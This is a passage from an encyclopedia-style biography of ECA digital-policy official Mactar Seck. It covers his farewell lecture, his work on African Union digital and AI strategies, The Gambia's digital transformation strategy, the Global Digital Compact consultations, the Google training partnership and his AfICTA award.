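Seck gave his lecture, "From Opportunity to Risk: Are We Prepared for Africa's Technological Revolution?", in a 40-minute slot in May 2026. According to ECA, he reviewed twenty years of progress in connectivity and digital policy, then discussed "seven major risks" and the gap between policy ambition and delivery. He also set out commitments for the future and areas where ECA could lead over the next ten years.

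ECA's summary does not list the seven risks. ECA's *Farewell Lecture of Mactar Seck* includes only one document, the agenda, and the recording's page has no transcript. His earlier interviews are not a sound basis for reconstructing the list, although cybercrime and poor electricity supply are obvious candidates.

The ECA agenda gave seven discussants five minutes each, followed by half an hour of questions:

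- Alison Gillwald, a professor at the University of Cape Town's Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance;
- Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology;
- Muhammadou Kah, a Gambian ambassador and vice-chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development;
- Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development;
- Moubarack Lo, president of the Emergence Institute;
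- Jimson Olufuye, who chairs the advisory council of AfICTA, the technology industry alliance that had given Seck its Africa ICT Champion Award;
- Salma Abbasi, head of the eWorldwide Group and an adviser on digital resilience and ethical AI.

Several of the discussants came from bodies that ECA regularly deals with, and ECA had organised the event partly to celebrate Seck's legacy. As the host, ECA was complimenting him when it called his assessment "compelling". ECA did not publish the discussants' remarks in writing, so it is unclear whether any disagreed with him.

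Seck spoke of ethical issues around AI as early as 2021. In the published interviews of 2021 and 2024, and in Benamara's report of the 2025 conversation, he did not mention loss of human control over AI systems or alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. ECA's summary of the lecture does not mention them either. He may have discussed them in the lecture itself or elsewhere, but his views on both are unknown.

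## Work with the African Union, governments and other partners

The AU adopts digital strategies and treaties for the continent, and ECA produces studies and drafts and organises meetings. Regional economic communities harmonise rules among neighbouring states, while national governments pass laws and raise much of the money. ECA has the least formal power of these bodies, so Seck's influence depended on what the others did with its work.

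### How the work is divided

Digital identity illustrates the intended division of work. The African Union's *Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)* asks the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to write common standards with the regional communities and ECA. These would cover the minimum data in an identity record, the format of biometric data such as fingerprints, and the checks that stop one person from registering twice. Each government would then have to adapt its laws and databases.

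A regional community can only harmonise rules among its own members. The strategy lists three separate cross-border payment systems, belonging to the East African Community, the Southern African Development Community and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa. None of them helps a Kenyan company pay a supplier in Senegal. The need to link the regions is a large part of the case for involving the AU and ECA.

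AU adoption does not guarantee implementation. The AU's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force. The strategy aimed for this to happen by 2020, but it happened only in June 2023. The strategy also warns of weak coordination among the continental institutions, including ECA, and says that without an immediate remedy the project is "destined to fail even before being implemented".

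ECA's meetings often start from research. In December 2024, Seck moderated a session at which a researcher presented a study of digital networks and human development over 23 years, according to Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #78 Digital Governance in Africa* (2024). The study used a fixed-effects regression, which tracks changes within each country and so removes the influence of lasting differences such as geography. Countries with better networks scored higher on development, and energy supply also mattered. But the method cannot rule out that development leads to better networks, rather than the other way round.

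### ECA's part in two AU strategies

Seck claimed that many AU policies had started with ECA or had its strong support. This can be partly checked against the AU's 2020 digital strategy and 2024 AI strategy.

The claim is fairly well supported for the digital strategy. The text cites an ECA resolution among the decisions behind the strategy and lists ECA first among the partners that helped the Commission draft it. In December 2019 the two bodies were finalising it together, according to *AUC, UNECA Finalizing Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa* (2019), by the Ethiopian News Agency (ENA). ECA also supplied an estimate that the continental free trade area would raise trade in goods among African countries by 15% to 25% by 2040.

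*IGF 2023 Open Forum #124 National digital transformation strategies in Africa* (2023), an Internet Governance Forum page, goes further and calls the strategy "co-developed with the ECA". ECA co-organised the session the page describes, so this may be ECA's own wording. Member states also amended the draft before they validated it.

The strategy does not name individual contributors. Stephen Karingi, the ECA official whom ENA quoted, ran the trade division. Seck's post in 2019 is unknown. He may have worked on the text, but there is no direct evidence of this.

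Seck was repeating AU policy in 2024 when he used almost the same words as the strategy, whose vision has Africa "as a producer and not only a consumer". His figure for the cost of cybercrime, however, was much higher than the strategy's. The strategy cites losses of 3.5 billion dollars in 2017, about 0.14% of the 2.5 trillion dollars it gives for the continent's combined GDP. In both 2023 and 2024, Seck put the cost at 10% of GDP, about seventy times that share.

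ECA had a smaller part in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The African Union Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work, and Souhila Amazouz, a senior policy officer there, coordinated the technical team. The acknowledgements credit about 45 people with "substantive contributions and inputs", including Seck and Dereje Ashenafi for ECA. The list also includes staff from five regional economic communities and people from the AU's working group on AI, whose members included Eric Armel N'Doumba, the president of the Brazzaville centre.

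The African Union Commission thanked UNESCO, not ECA, for technical support. According to the African Union, it also planned online consultations for April 2024 that were open to anyone interested. The AU's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra that July. The strategy's call to action assigns tasks to the Commission, governments, companies and development partners, but does not name ECA. Governments are to write national AI strategies and raise money domestically, and the Commission is to prepare a five-year implementation plan and host a yearly conference on AI safety and security.

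Seck therefore has a documented personal part in the AI strategy, but its size is unknown, and he could have drafted whole passages or only commented at one meeting. "Strong support" fairly describes ECA's role in the digital strategy but may overstate its role in the AI strategy. There is little evidence that either policy started with ECA. The ECA resolution is one of several decisions behind the digital strategy, and most of the others came from the AU.

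### The Gambia's digital strategy

The Gambia offers the best record of Seck's work with a single government. According to The Gambia's Ministry of Communications and Digital Economy, the government began work on a digital transformation strategy in December 2022, with technical and financial support from ECA. It then went through these stages:

1. In January 2023 ECA's team visited the country and began consultations.
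2. Over eight months, ECA's consultants developed the strategy in talks with every ministry, the immigration department and the police. ECA used three consultants in all.
3. In June 2023 the ministry and ECA held a regional workshop in Banjul on making digital identity and payment systems work across borders, ECA reported.
4. In November ECA announced that a workshop to validate the strategy would take place on 19 and 20 December.
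5. The validation workshop took place in May 2024, five months later than planned. Seck spoke there alongside the minister, Ousman Bah, and the ministry's permanent secretary, Lamin Camara, according to ECA.

The ministry says Seck led the process for ECA, while its director of e-government led it for The Gambia. The ministry's account is much stronger evidence than a general statement about ECA's support, because it names Seck and comes from the government he advised. He managed the work, and the consultants probably did most of the writing.

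Estonia's e-Governance Academy, like ECA, advised The Gambia. It prepared the *National Digital Economy Master Plan* (2023) for the country's Ministry of Communications and Digital Economy, with money from a joint AU and European Union project. The plan runs to 2033. Within about a year, two outside teams were writing digital plans for the same small country. The plans may complement each other, but the overlap can also be a sign of the weak coordination the AU warned about.

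Seck discussed the Gambian work on 11 October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum in Japan, in a session that ECA organised with the UN University's e-governance unit. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *National digital transformation strategies in Africa*. An earlier programme (Digital Watch, 2023) listed speakers from the AU Commission and ITU, and Cabo Verde's secretary of state for innovation, but none of them spoke. João Cruz, Cabo Verde's director of state modernisation, represented the country. Camara, standing in for Bah, said Seck had been "very instrumental" in a separate Gambian strategy on digital identity.

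Camara said the identity system would draw on digital addresses, SIM card registrations, birth records, passports and bank accounts. The different offices that held these records would have to cooperate. Seck said ECA would help integrate the address system.

Sam George, a Ghanaian member of parliament, said that a SIM register can give police a suspect's name, but they may still be unable to find somebody who moves often and lives on a street without addresses. Cruz replied that tracking registered SIM cards could look like surveillance and cause privacy problems. His warning applies to The Gambia's plan, since linking the databases would help any official with access find people, even those not suspected of a crime.

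The newspaper The Point reported that Abdou Karim Jallow, the head of The Gambia's ICT agency, later named the Digital Transformation Strategy as a national priority. The strategy's effect on public services is unclear. In 2023, Camara said that rural connections and the price of devices were still obstacles.

### Projects that governments dropped

At the same forum, Seck gave two examples of ECA's limits. One government asked for help raising tax revenue, and ECA developed a digital system that Seck said could bring in about 55% more. Customs and finance officials rejected it because they expected problems with their staff. In another country, a personnel system showed that 5,000 people were drawing salaries without working at the ministry, and that project was closed too.

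Seck did not name the countries, so his account is hard to check. Digital Watch's automatically generated summary presents both cases as successes, but in the transcript Seck complains that governments had not used the systems. He concluded that digital tools can reduce corruption only if political leaders are committed to using them. If his account is accurate, the obstacle in both cases was officials who stood to lose if the systems worked.

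He also criticised governments for writing digital strategies without involving parliaments, which have to pass the laws. ECA planned to start training parliamentarians in the digital economy, cybersecurity and financial technology in early 2024. A member of Cameroon's parliament thanked Seck for similar earlier work.

### Ethiopia and Rwanda

ECA says it also recruited consultants for Ethiopia's national identity programme, helped obtain a software licence for checking the quality of biometric data, and paid for staff to attend conferences.

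In Rwanda, ECA supported plans for an African centre of excellence in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics education. The centre is supposed to train teachers, improve the curriculum and introduce students to new technologies. Forty stakeholders contributed to its founding strategy, which was endorsed at a workshop. ECA's account describes the centre's aims but does not report any classes or students, or mention Seck in connection with Rwanda.

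### Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact

ECA mainly gathered African positions for the Global Digital Compact before the UN's member states negotiated the text. The July 2023 meeting in Cape Town led to an African declaration with eight themes, which ECA submitted to the UN's technology envoy. After the first draft of the compact came out in 2024, ECA consulted African governments and others again. It also held further sessions on data governance, and others with companies and young people.

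Sorene Assefa, ECA's expert on cybersecurity and digital governance, described these steps at the December 2024 session. Seck, who moderated, said the compact had captured the more important African concerns but not all of them. He did not say which had been left out. Even a close match between the declaration and the compact would be weak evidence of ECA's influence, because states outside Africa also wanted measures such as wider internet access.

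Namibia co-facilitated the summit at which states adopted the compact. Its ICT minister said African countries now needed costed plans, for instance two million dollars in each of the first two years, and that without them "it's all talk". In Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact*, Moctar Yedaly of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise similarly said the AU's own strategies lacked concrete implementation plans and African funding.

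### Training and policy research with Google

The 2024 agreement with Google gave ECA access to some of the resources it lacked. The two organisations and Camden Education aim to teach science and technology, including robotics, to 5,000 students in 14 African countries. They also plan to hold national robotics competitions and prepare teams for the World Robot Olympiad. Claver Gatete, ECA's Executive Secretary, announced the agreement. Seck's role in it is unknown, though the subjects fell within his section's work.

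Partnerships with Google make sense because African governments need many more people with technical skills, and the company has money, teachers and software. In its AI strategy, the African Union asks companies to help build skills, datasets and computing capacity.

Yedaly said Africa was losing control of its data and digital infrastructure to foreign commercial interests, which he called "digital colonisation". He told Africans who thought of themselves as customers that they were "the menu itself". Seck had expressed a milder form of this concern in 2023, when he said African countries should own their data and use it to create jobs.

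The robotics courses carry little of this risk, because students can take what they learn to any employer. The research on AI policy is more troubling. It is meant to give governments policy blueprints and regulatory frameworks for AI and cloud computing, both of which Google sells. Google's expertise could improve the research, but the company has an obvious interest in light rules and in governments buying its services. ECA does not say who chooses the research questions or has the final say over the results. Independent review, open publication and work with competitors would reduce the risk. In 2023 Seck mentioned a separate ECA programme for the private sector with the Chinese company Alibaba.

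### The Africa ICT Alliance award

The Africa ICT Alliance (AfICTA), which describes itself as led by the private sector, brings together technology associations, companies and individuals. It named Seck one of three Africa ICT Champions at its November 2023 summit, according to AfICTA's *Dr. Mactar Seck, Chief of Section, UNECA, Mr. Kashifu Abdulahi Inuwa*. The others were the head of Nigeria's information technology agency and Inye Kemabonta, AfICTA's national coordinator.

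AfICTA's nominating committee ran a nomination and election to choose the winners. The alliance praised Seck's "sterling contribution to ICT-enabled growth and development in Africa" but did not cite a particular project. AfICTA reported that Seck received the award at the Africa Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa the following year and dedicated it to his team and ECA's Executive Secretary.

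AfICTA and ECA work together. AfICTA's founder, Jimson Olufuye, helped present the award, spoke weeks later on a panel about the Global Digital Compact that Seck moderated, and was a discussant at the farewell lecture. People who had worked with Seck were well placed to judge him, but the award is better evidence of his standing among industry colleagues than of what his policies achieved.
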